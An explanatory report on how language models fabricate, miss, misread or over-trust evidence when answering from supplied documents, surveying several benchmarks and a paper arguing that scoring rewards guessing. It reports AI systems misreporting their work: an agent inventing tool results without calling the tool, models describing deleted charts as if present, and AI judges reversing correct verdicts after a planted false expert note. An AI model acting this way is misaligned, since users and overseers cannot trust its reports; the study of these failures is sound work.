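# Misreading or inventing: how language models err when all the evidence is in front of them

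## Closed evidence, invented evidence and misread evidence

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one word fragment at a time, what should come next. People increasingly use such models to answer questions about a fixed body of material. An insurer might hand over a claims file and ask what happened, or a lawyer might paste in a judgment and ask whether it supports a sentence in a brief. The model may cite evidence that does not exist, or it may misread evidence that does, for example by skipping the page that matters or reversing the meaning of a sentence. Misreadings are harder to catch than inventions, because a reader can expose an invented document by looking for it but has to reread the page to find a misreading.

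Both kinds of error are often called "hallucination", a word that does little to distinguish them. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. They found it applied to factual mistakes, unfaithful summaries, faulty reasoning and even openly uncertain answers, often without a definition.

### How a model answers from supplied text

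The prompt is the text a model works from when it answers. It consists of the question, any instructions, and any documents that a user or software has added. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. A small file fits whole. For a larger one, a search component can select passages that look relevant and add only those to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Alternatively, the model can work as an agent and request documents one at a time with a search or file-opening tool. In either case, the model cannot use a document that nobody fetched, even if it would settle the question.

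Besides the prompt, a model draws on facts and associations that it learned from its training text and stores in its numerical parameters. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The model uses both sources in the same calculation of the next word fragment, and nothing in the output marks which of them a given word came from.

Grounding means giving a model source material and requiring its answer to rest on that material. The requirement is usually a sentence in the prompt. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a typical one: "stick to the answers provided solely by the text in the passage provided". They still judged about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful to the passage.

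How strongly a model's knowledge from training interferes with its use of the supplied text seems to depend on the task. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on whether a supplied legal text supported a claim, and reports evidence that this knowledge can override the text. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found hardly any such effect when models turned structured data into sentences. Data that contradicted real-world facts lowered faithfulness by 0.049 points on a five-point scale according to one AI grader, and by 0.177 according to another. Judging whether a passage supports a legal claim gives a model much more opportunity to use prior knowledge than putting a data record into words does, which probably explains much of the difference.

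A closed evidence base is a fixed set of material that the model must use exclusively and that a reader can check every statement against. For example, *Honkaku Bench* tests models on detective stories that contain every necessary clue, so missing information cannot explain a wrong answer. Real files may not contain all the necessary evidence, so the correct response is sometimes abstention, which means saying that the evidence does not answer the question.

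Despite the similar name, a closed evidence base does not follow the closed-world assumption in logic, under which, as *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) notes, any statement missing from a knowledge base counts as false. If no document in a theft file mentions a guard dog, the file supports neither the claim that there was a dog nor the claim that there wasn't.

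### Faithful, true, or neither

A model's output is faithful if it agrees with the supplied material and factual if it agrees with the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, provides the standard illustration. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for London mayor, and a model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, and the journalist's own summary includes it, but the article never mentions it, so the date is factual but unfaithful. When a document contains a mistake and the model repeats it accurately, the output is faithful but not factual.

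Whether a true addition counts as a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accepted correct background knowledge in news summaries, though in their sample over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. The rule is stricter with a closed evidence base, because a reader should be able to trace each statement to the file. Even then, "2016" is a poor example of invention. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for statements that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. In their example, an article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus putting on a green jacket and the summary says he won the Masters, which anyone who follows golf would consider a plain reading of the article.

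The older scheme divides errors into intrinsic and extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error as one that the source can neither support nor contradict. If the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which is not in the source, the error is extrinsic.

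Intrinsic errors correspond only roughly to misinterpretation (a wrong statement or conclusion drawn from material that is in the file), and extrinsic errors only roughly to fabrication (stating as evidence something that appears nowhere in it), partly because the definition has shifted over the years. Maynez and colleagues classified an error by where its parts came from. They classed "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article and the model had combined them wrongly. Under the later wording, the same phrase is extrinsic because the article does not settle whether Khan had ever been mayor.

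This is why misreadings are often classed as extrinsic. The Nicklaus article in the study by Ding and colleagues also describes a day with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record from 2002. A summary credited the record to one player, Camilo Villegas, for his two holes-in-one. The model clearly took the record from the article but attached it to the wrong feat. The article doesn't strictly contradict the claim, however, so it is labelled "Fabricated".

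Other errors neither contradict the source nor go beyond it, such as faithfully repeating an unreliable document or leaving out the decisive page. Published schemes disagree about how to classify omissions. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, does not count them as unfaithful, because an incomplete answer invents nothing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, make omission one of their eleven error types, alongside contradiction of the input and baseless information. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) argues for counting omissions on practical grounds, because a score based only on the share of a model's claims that have support rewards the model for claiming very little.

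### A warehouse theft

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Forty-eight boxed drills disappear from a warehouse overnight, and the owner asks a model who took them. The file contains five documents.

1. A stock sheet, with 48 boxes in bay 4 at 18:00 on Tuesday 3 March and none at 07:00 on Wednesday.
2. The log of the loading door's badge reader. It has one entry between the two counts: badge 17, at 02:14. Badge 17 belongs to Owen Pratt, the night guard.
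3. A statement by Lena Moss, the shift supervisor: "I went home at ten. Pratt never told me he had lent anyone his badge. Someone smashed the side window in January, and the boards we nailed over it were still in place on Wednesday morning."
4. A technician's note from Monday 2 March. The badge reader on the loading door sometimes records the wrong badge number, and the repair is due on Friday.
5. An email from a van-hire firm. Carl Voss, who left the warehouse's staff in December, hired a van on Tuesday evening and returned it at 05:00 on Wednesday with an empty drill carton of the same brand inside.

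A good answer would be that the drills disappeared between the two counts, that Voss and the 02:14 entry both deserve a closer look, and that the file does not show who took the drills. A model could give a worse answer in at least six ways.

A model that writes "Camera footage shows Pratt loading the boxes into a van" when there is no footage in the file has fabricated evidence. Agents with tools can also fabricate tool results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to run a verification tool before going on, but made up the results without calling any tool.

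The answer "The thief got in through the smashed side window" fits a familiar story about burglaries, but Moss's statement rules it out, because the window broke in January and the boards were intact. This is a pattern-matching error, in which the model answers from a familiar association or surface cue although the text gives a different answer or leaves the question open. People do this too. Kim and colleagues recall the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) isolates a related error called semantic override, in which the prompt explicitly gives a symbol or term a new meaning and the model keeps using the usual one.

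In semantic misreading, the model uses the right sentence but gets its meaning wrong, as in the answer "Pratt told Moss that he had never lent anyone his badge." The model has moved the "never", so Pratt now denies lending the badge when he says nothing about it in the statement. An investigator might then accuse him of lying. Semantic misreading also includes mistakes about time, scope, speaker or referent, such as the misplaced golf record.

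Over-trust means taking a statement in the evidence as true although other evidence, or the nature of its source, gives reason to doubt it. The answer "Pratt's badge opened the loading door at 02:14" is an example. It reports document 2 correctly, but document 4 gives a good reason to doubt the badge number. Checking the answer against document 2 alone would miss this error.

The answer "Voss stole the drills, since he had a van that night and a drill carton in the back" overstates its evidence. Both facts are in the file, but they only make Voss a suspect. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested models on real investigations of accidents, vehicle defects and server outages. They define overstatement in nearly the same way, as an answer that "presents as established what the evidence only suggests". An answer can name the right cause and still overstate the evidence.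 In their tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the correct cause in 84% of cases and overstated its evidence in 91%.

Finally, suppose the model works as an agent, opens documents 1 to 4 and writes, "Nothing in the file points to anyone outside the current staff." It has read those documents correctly, but it never looked at the email, which was also in the file. This is missed evidence, a term that also covers material the model had in its prompt and did not use.

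Missed evidence is hard to measure from a finished report. In *how good are slop vestigators*, a 2026 test on LessWrong, agents without web access investigated a fixed archive of logs, and a grader compared their reports with one written by human researchers. The best model averaged 51.5% on a score that combined coverage of the human findings with the quality of the summary. But the reports were limited to 3,000 words. When the testers asked for 5,000, GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points, so the model had found some of the missing facts and left them out of the shorter reports.

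### Sorting a wrong answer

Checks for the six errors need to follow a particular order, because each check assumes the answer passed the one before. For example, a reader can check whether an answer reports a document correctly only if the document exists.

1. Is the cited item in the file? If not, the error is fabrication. "Item" includes any quotation or detail that the answer attributes to a document.
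2. Did the model open it, along with the other documents that bear on the question? If not, the error is missed evidence.
3. Does the answer report its meaning correctly? If not, the error is a semantic misreading or a pattern-matching error.
4. Does the answer weigh its reliability? If not, the error is over-trust.
5. Does the conclusion follow? If not, the error is overstatement.

By convention, the first "no" determines the label. The drawback is that an answer with both an invented quotation and a wild conclusion counts only as fabrication.

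The second check needs a record of what the model opened, and it can change the picture considerably. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) analyses 6,000 answers to questions whose evidence lies in several paragraphs, all of them available to the system. Of the 2,758 answers that failed to match the reference, 1,510 came after the system had read every paragraph it needed, and 1,248 after it had skipped at least one. Without the reading record, the two groups would look alike. (Some of the 1,510 may not be errors at all, since the matching rule also rejects correct answers in different words.)

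The third check groups two errors together because the wording of an answer often doesn't show which one occurred. Whoever blames the smashed window may have skimmed Moss's sentence and relied on a familiar story, or may have tried to follow the sentence and failed. Telling which usually takes an experiment, such as changing the familiar detail and seeing whether the answer changes too.

Some answers are hard to classify even at the first check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave models legal citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. When models accepted a bad citation, about two-thirds of the time they claimed that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" a proposition it did not contain. These answers count as fabrication because the procedure classifies only the output, and the claimed content is not on the page. But the cause looks like pattern-matching,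 since the page concerned the same dispute, often the same statute, and the models apparently treated that overlap as enough.

Pattern-matching, semantic misreading and over-trust are working labels for this report, not a standard scheme. The closest published work covers only over-trust. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge other AI agents' work and have tools to inspect the results. The researchers added a false note to the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one run, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated but still marked the migration as failed.

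A panel of three models, one of them also a judge in the study, then compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without the note and assigned it one of three causes. In over-trust, the judge investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the same conclusion, then reversed it to match the note. In hallucination, it justified the change by inventing evidence or a requirement that the task didn't include. In under-investigation, it searched less and stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note. Over-trust accounted for 67% of harmful reversals by one Claude judge and 75% by the other.

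The second and third causes are close to fabrication and missed evidence. The scheme defines over-trust more narrowly than the warehouse example does, because the judge must first have found the right answer. A model that repeats the door log and never considers the technician's note would not qualify. The scheme also has no class for a judge that misreads what it finds. *ChemDeduce* (2026), which has models identify unknown chemicals through simulated experiments, has a class for misread evidence but no named class for invented observations. Its largest classes of error are premature conclusions, at 42.5% on average, and misread evidence, at 37.3%.

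## Questions the documents cannot answer: the RIKER tests

Fabrication is the easiest of the six errors to measure on its own. A tester asks about something that isn't in the file, such as the camera footage in the warehouse case, and counts every specific answer as an invention. The tester must first be sure the information is missing, which is easy with five documents but hard with several hundred, because somebody would have to read them all.

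In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) avoids this problem by creating the facts first and then the documents. The method, called RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), has four steps.

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties, rents and dates, and with the links between them.
2. Templates turn the database into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. They vary the tone, the order of sections and the optional clauses. An agent who closes a lease can turn up again in a field report and a staff evaluation, as in a real company's files.
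3. The program draws questions from the same database, along with their answers.
4. The model receives all the documents in its prompt and answers the questions. A program compares each answer with the database.

No language model writes the documents or grades the answers, so a model's habits can't distort the test. Knowledge from training doesn't help, because the tenants and rents are invented. If a collection leaks into training data, a tester can generate a new one. Roig generated three more collections, and the overall accuracy of the two strongest models varied by only 1.5 percentage points.

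In the first study, about half the questions ask for a fact from one document, such as a monthly rent. Another 40%, such as how many leases a landlord holds, require facts from several documents. The remaining 10% are traps, which the documents cannot answer. Some traps name a person or company that appears in no document, and the right answer is "Unknown". Others ask for a detail that a document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause, and the right answer is "N/A". Roig's fabrication rate is the share of traps that a model gets wrong.

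This is close to fabrication as defined earlier, but not identical. If a tenant doesn't exist, any rent the model gives for that tenant must be false. But the answer key can't show whether the model made the figure up or copied it from a real tenant with a similar name. Confusion is even easier in the second kind of trap, since a lease without a pet deposit may well have a security deposit. Roig combines both kinds of trap in one rate, so an unknown part of it may come from real facts attached to the wrong thing.

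The wording of the questions may also raise the rate. RIKER tells models how to format their answers, for example "Reply with only the number", so that a program can read them. If a trap question includes that instruction, a model that follows it literally cannot reply that there is no such number.

### How often the models invented an answer

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) applied the method to 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Roig gave them 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In the first study, these lengths came to 110, 369 and 637 documents.

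Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperature settings, and the whole study used 172 billion tokens. The token count overstates the size of the test, because nearly all of it is input, mostly the same documents resubmitted with each new question. The number of separate traps was modest. Roig's percentages at 32K fit a set of 126 traps, in which case the best result, 1.19%, would be 12 inventions in 1,008 answers.

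| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128K tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200K tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

At 32K, most of the other strong models fabricated answers to 5 to 7% of the trap questions, and the median model to about 25%. Because these rates cover only the trap questions, a typical model doesn't necessarily invent a quarter of everything it writes about a file. The overall share of fabrication depends heavily on how many traps a test contains. The rates are best cases, because Roig reports each model at whichever temperature and hardware gave the lowest figure. At the setting that gave GLM 4.5 its best overall accuracy, its fabrication rate was 1.88%.

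Roig concludes that longer documents are the strongest driver of fabrication. The table exaggerates the effect, however, because the models change from row to row. Roig left out models that don't support the longer prompts, and only two of the seven that stayed below 10% at 32K were tested at 200K. Among the eleven models tested at all three lengths, the median fabrication rate was 23% at 32K, 22% at 128K and 41% at 200K, so it rose only after 128K. Qwen3 Next, the best of the eleven, went from 7% at 32K to 10% at 200K.

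Temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token. At 0, the model always takes the most likely one, and many developers choose this setting in the hope of more factual answers. Roig argues against it as a general rule. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, one of the three higher settings tested (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) gave the lowest fabrication rate 48 times, and 0 gave it 42 times. But if temperature made no difference, 0 would give the lowest rate only about a quarter of the time, so 42 out of 90 is hardly evidence against it. The differences between settings were also often small.

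Temperature had a clearer effect on how often the model repeated itself until it reached the output limit. With 128K tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at temperature 0 and in 2% at temperature 1. Raising the temperature for long documents will probably produce more usable answers, but it shouldn't be expected to reduce how often the model invents them.

These rates may differ for other documents and models. The test documents are in English and contain none of the scanning errors, odd formatting or contradictions of a real archive. Real files would probably be harder to read, though it is less obvious that models would invent more when reading them. Roig tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the open-weight models date from around Christmas 2025 or earlier. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and so has a commercial interest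 in the subject, although none of the tested models is Kamiwaza's.

The rates for individual models are rough. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated on 20.4% of traps at 128K in Roig's first study and on 7.7% in the second. Qwen3 Next's rate fell from 40.9% to 7.0% at 32K, where the first study had only about eleven traps. In one such discrepancy, DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated more than twice as often on one company's chips as on another's, and Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the models were the cause. The first paper's discussion also gives accuracy figures for one model that disagree with its tables. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text of both papers.

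### Reading well and knowing when to stop

Both studies support the conclusion that a model can be good at finding facts and still bad at reporting that a fact is missing, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rates. In the first study, with 128K of documents, DeepSeek-V3 answered 88.3% of the single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 30.4% of the traps. (Roig calls the 88.3% figure "grounding", a narrower use of the word than the one introduced earlier.) The second study found almost the same fabrication rate for this model, 30.5%.

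Two models tested at 32K in Roig's second study contrast even more sharply. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B read about equally well, answering 91.5% and 90.2% of single-document questions correctly. But when the documents did not contain the answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one for 3.4% of the questions and Llama for 49.5%.

The scores can differ this much because finding an answer and rejecting a poor match are separate tasks. A model that always returns the closest match it can find will usually be right when the documents contain the answer, so it gets a high reading score. But it will fail every trap question, because passing requires rejecting even the best match. Ordinary reading questions never require this, so a benchmark made up only of them would not show the difference between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B.

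Accurate reading is clearly not enough to prevent fabrication, but it seems to help. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10% at 32K also read with more than 91% accuracy.

Roig thinks that restraint comes from training more than from size, and that a model's family predicts it better than its number of parameters. The first claim is plausible, because size alone doesn't determine the rate of fabrication. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 fabricated on 40.0% (8B), 49.5% (70B) and 26.5% (405B) of the traps at 32K. But family is also a poor guide. DeepSeek V3 had a rate of 26.5% and its successor V3.1 had 6.4%, while GLM 4.5 had 1.2% and the newer GLM 4.7 had 16.3%, so a buyer would need to test the exact version.

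GLM-4.6 shows that restraint can also disappear within a single version.

| GLM-4.6 | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, first study | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Fabrication, second study | 7.0% | 13.8% | 71.6% |
| Reading accuracy, first study | 93.6% | 91.4% | 47.3% |

Between 32K and 128K, the model read almost as well as before but fabricated about twice as often. At 200K, its reading collapsed too. A model that reads poorly can still answer "Unknown" instead of inventing an answer. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, read almost as badly at 200K in the first study, with 54.3% correct, but fabricated on only 33.0% of the traps.

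### Questions about deleted images

In the most extreme version of this test, OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and deleted all the charts. If a model still reports a value from a chart, it cannot have misread the chart, so the test avoids the ambiguity in RIKER's traps. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, gives deception rates of 87% for the older reasoning model o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which here presumably means answering as though the chart were there.

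The improvement may not extend far beyond this kind of test. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. For some of these tasks, OpenAI had removed important content from the request, much as it did in the test. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share the model recognised rose only from 44% to 53%.

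The low rate did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives a rate of 88.8% for GPT-5.2 on missing images. The instructions or the grading may have changed between the two reports, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from conversations that resemble ordinary use, which is a different measure. Most users attach the image they ask about, so a model could rarely deceive anyone in ordinary use and still invent an answer nearly every time the image is missing.

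### Does scoring reward guessing?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 28 May 2026) argues that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards them for guessing. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, first published the argument in September 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

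The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. To show why this leads to errors, Kalai and colleagues turn writing into a sorting task. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random but plausible errors. Count the model as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

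error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their true total, and pretraining tends to make it small. V/E is also small for a question such as when a stranger's birthday is, which has 364 wrong answers for every right one.

Sorting is hard when facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

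This half of the argument has little to do with RIKER, where the documents supply every fact a model needs. The half about scoring is more relevant. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so even a very unlikely guess is worth making.

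If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, and more than 75% sure when it is three. But of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

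They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

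The researchers then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. One line in the prompt made a cautious model guess, which is a reason to take the worry about RIKER's "Reply with only the number" seriously.

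Stating a penalty for wrong answers has the opposite effect, but not a strong enough one. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty for a wrong answer. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The scoring argument explains only part of what Roig found. It plausibly explains why a model might read well and still guess on traps, since developers choose between models using tests that reward finding answers and rarely penalize invention. It does much less to explain the gap between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B. Their developers presumably care about much the same benchmarks, so the difference must come from something else, such as how much each developer trained its model to decline to answer.

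A learned habit of guessing explains the effect of length even less well. Training ends before anyone gives the model a file, so whatever GLM-4.6 learned about guessing was the same at 32K and at 200K. The most likely cause of the jump is that the model lost track of a very long prompt. The habit could then explain why it gave a name or a number when it might have answered "Unknown", but not why it lost track.

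The best support for this explanation comes from the deleted images. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, and its deception rate was 9%, compared with 87% for o3. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the reward may not account for the whole drop. The *Nature* paper also has four authors, three of whom work or have worked for OpenAI. Its experiments used questions without documents, where a guess has some chance of being right, unlike a guess on a RIKER trap, although the model may not detect the difference. A more direct test would be to state a penalty for wrong answers next to RIKER's trap questions and measure how far the fabrication rate falls at each document length. If it fell sharply at 32K and hardly moved at 200K, scoring would explain the ordinary rate of invention but not the collapse on long documents.

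## Evidence missed and evidence misread: office archives and multi-step questions

RIKER's trap questions isolate invention by asking for facts that the documents don't contain. But most questions people ask about a file do have an answer in it. A model that gets one of these wrong may have overlooked the right page, misread it or invented an answer. The most useful studies keep a full record of what the model opened, to distinguish overlooking a page from misreading it.

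### An archive too large to read

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitates office work with an archive of 9,664 real documents, including official reports, statistical yearbooks and spreadsheets. The documents are sorted into eight collections by field, such as law, finance and agriculture. The archive totals 372 million tokens. Even the smallest collection has 22 million, about 110 times as many as the longest prompts in the RIKER tests, so an agent has to search instead of reading everything. The agent works through a command line, where it can open files and run calculations, but it has no internet access and must finish within 200 turns and one hour.

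Each of the 362 questions belongs to one collection and has a single numerical answer that a program can check. The agent has to combine facts from several files that may use different terms, units or years. For one question about German renewable energy, the agent must first find the technologies whose subsidised output grew more slowly than the total while their subsidies grew faster. From these it picks the one with record spending on new plants, then compares the average growth of its output with the average growth of investment in it. The figures are spread over several years of reports from a regulator and a ministry. The correct answer is −18.03 percentage points.

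AI agents wrote the questions, then reworded them so that searching for a question's words wouldn't lead straight to the evidence. Guo and colleagues discarded any question that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer without the documents, and any that all three models on a panel answered correctly. The remaining questions are harder and much more indirect than those an office worker would normally ask.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.4% correct, followed by GPT-5.5 with 54.7%. GLM-5.1 and two DeepSeek models scored between 40% and 50%, and three small models scored 11% or less. Graduate researchers using only a text editor and its search function got 82.5% right on a sample of 40 questions, compared with 60.0% for Gemini, so the questions are answerable.

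The researchers examined every wrong run and sorted the failures into five categories, only some of which correspond to the errors in the warehouse case.

| AGORA category | What the agent did | Closest error in the warehouse scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete inspection | Skipped a document it needed | Missed evidence |
| Evidence misidentification | Opened the right files but took the wrong value from them | Semantic misreading or pattern-matching |
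| Instruction non-following | Ignored a requirement stated in the question | None (it misread the question, not the evidence) |
| Resource exhaustion | Ran out of context window, turns, time or computing resources | None |
| Hallucination | Fabricated an answer, or forgot something it had found earlier | Fabrication or missed evidence |

The first three categories account for most of the failures in nearly all the models. The five stronger models each hallucinated on fewer than 12% of questions, while the small ones did so on about 40%.

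These percentages are shares of all 362 questions, not of the wrong answers, which exaggerates the contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 41% of the questions wrong, so a hallucination rate just under 12% would be nearly 30% of its errors. The small models got almost everything wrong, so their 40% is only 41% to 45% of their errors. Small models do seem to invent more, but part of the gap exists because they get more questions wrong.

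The hallucination category also overstates fabrication, because it includes forgotten findings. If an agent reads the right figure early in a run but has lost track of it fifty turns later, it has missed evidence and hasn't necessarily invented anything. Guo and colleagues don't report how many cases were like this, so their results show only that outright fabrication affected fewer than 12% of questions for the stronger models.

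A typical misreading occurred when the agent had to calculate a growth rate from a table. Only GPT-5.5 found the correct answer, 51%. Some other models read the wrong part of the table, and some reported the growth factor as a percentage, which gave 151%. Both mistakes start from real figures in the right document, and neither would be obvious to a reader who saw only the final number.

GPT-5.5's most common failure was running out of resources, which happened on 24.6% of the questions, more than half of those it got wrong. No DeepSeek model ran out on more than 1.1%. Many of GPT-5.5's errors are therefore weak evidence of how well it reads. Its accuracy also depended on the software around it, rising from 54.8% to 68.3% on a sample of 104 questions when the researchers ran it in OpenHands, a more elaborate agent program than the minimal one used for the main results.

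The same sample provides good evidence that searching is itself a major difficulty. When the researchers mixed all eight collections into one folder, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5%. The questions, evidence and correct answers were the same, so the extra failures must have come from the added irrelevant documents. When the researchers kept all the documents in separate folders by field, accuracy was 56.7%. At least for GPT-5.5, separate folders made up for having eight times as many collections to search. The benefit was less clear for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose accuracy fell from 46.2% to 40.4% with separate folders and to 37.5% with one mixed folder.

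Studies of other documents also find that invention is the smaller problem. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) classified 20,682 failures from twenty models. Missing or incomplete retrieval accounted for about 49%, comprehension errors for about 45% and fabricated information for 9%, with some failures in more than one category. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested agents on business data. Wrong values, extra items and missing items made up 73% of the best system's answer errors. These categories are based only on comparing the agent's answer with the expected one, so a missing item could be something the agent never found or something it read and left out.

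Better searching also changes which errors remain. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find the right document in only 4.0% of cases, the lowest rate among the agents, but had the highest rate of comprehension failure. An agent that finds more of the right documents has more opportunities to misread them, so this doesn't necessarily make it a worse reader than the others.

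### Wrong answers after reading everything

The AGORA categories rest on the researchers' judgement of each run, while *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* uses a more mechanical record. Its questions come from three public collections, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require a model to link facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question comes with ten or twenty paragraphs, and labels hidden from the model mark the ones it needs. The model sees only the titles at first and may open up to six paragraphs. A fresh call to the same model then receives the question and the opened text, without the earlier reasoning, and writes the answer.

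The study ran 1,000 questions from each collection on two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. As reported earlier, 1,510 failures came after a model had read every needed paragraph, and 1,248 came after it had left at least one unread. This fairly even split combines very different results.

| Questions | Model | Answers that failed to match | Share of these with a needed paragraph unread |
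|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Haiku 4.5 | 398 | 8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 344 | 23% |
| HotpotQA | Haiku 4.5 | 457 | 37% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 412 | 53% |
| MuSiQue | Haiku 4.5 | 593 | 63% |
| MuSiQue | GPT-4.1 Mini | 554 | 68% |

The same model, following the same procedure, missed paragraphs it needed in 63% of its failures on MuSiQue but only 8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A MuSiQue question can need as many as four paragraphs out of twenty, and the model is allowed to open only six, so it has little room for a wrong choice. Tests on MuSiQue alone would suggest that models mostly fail to find evidence, and tests on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone would suggest that they mostly fail to understand it.

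A model can have all the evidence and still answer wrongly, as GPT-4.1 Mini did when asked to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. One paragraph in the documents identifies Eleanor de Bohun as his mother, and another identifies Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, so the aunt is Mary. The study tested the model with a different method, which allows five attempts and has the model write notes on what went wrong after each failure. In all five attempts, the model read both relationships and answered "Eleanor". Her name does appear in the documents, so checking for invented names would not catch the error.

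The figure of 1,510 overstates how often models misread, because the matching rule is so strict that "Mary de Bohun, his mother's sister" counts as a failure when the reference is "Mary de Bohun". The study also scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with the reference. The published averages imply a mean of about 34 for failures where the model had read everything, compared with 21 for those where it had missed a paragraph. Correct answers worded differently from the reference therefore probably make up a larger share of the first group, which makes misreading look more common relative to missed evidence than it is.

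### Supplying the missing passage

A reading record can show that the model missed a passage, but not that this caused the wrong answer, because the model might have misread the passage even if it had found it. Supplying the passage and asking again, to see whether the answer becomes right, can help to separate missed evidence from misread evidence.

In the warehouse case, the agent never opened the email about the hired van and wrote that nothing in the file pointed to anyone outside the current staff. Suppose the owner adds the email to the prompt and repeats the question. If the agent then mentions Voss, it made the original error because it hadn't read the email. If it repeats its first answer, reading the email would not have been enough to prevent the error.

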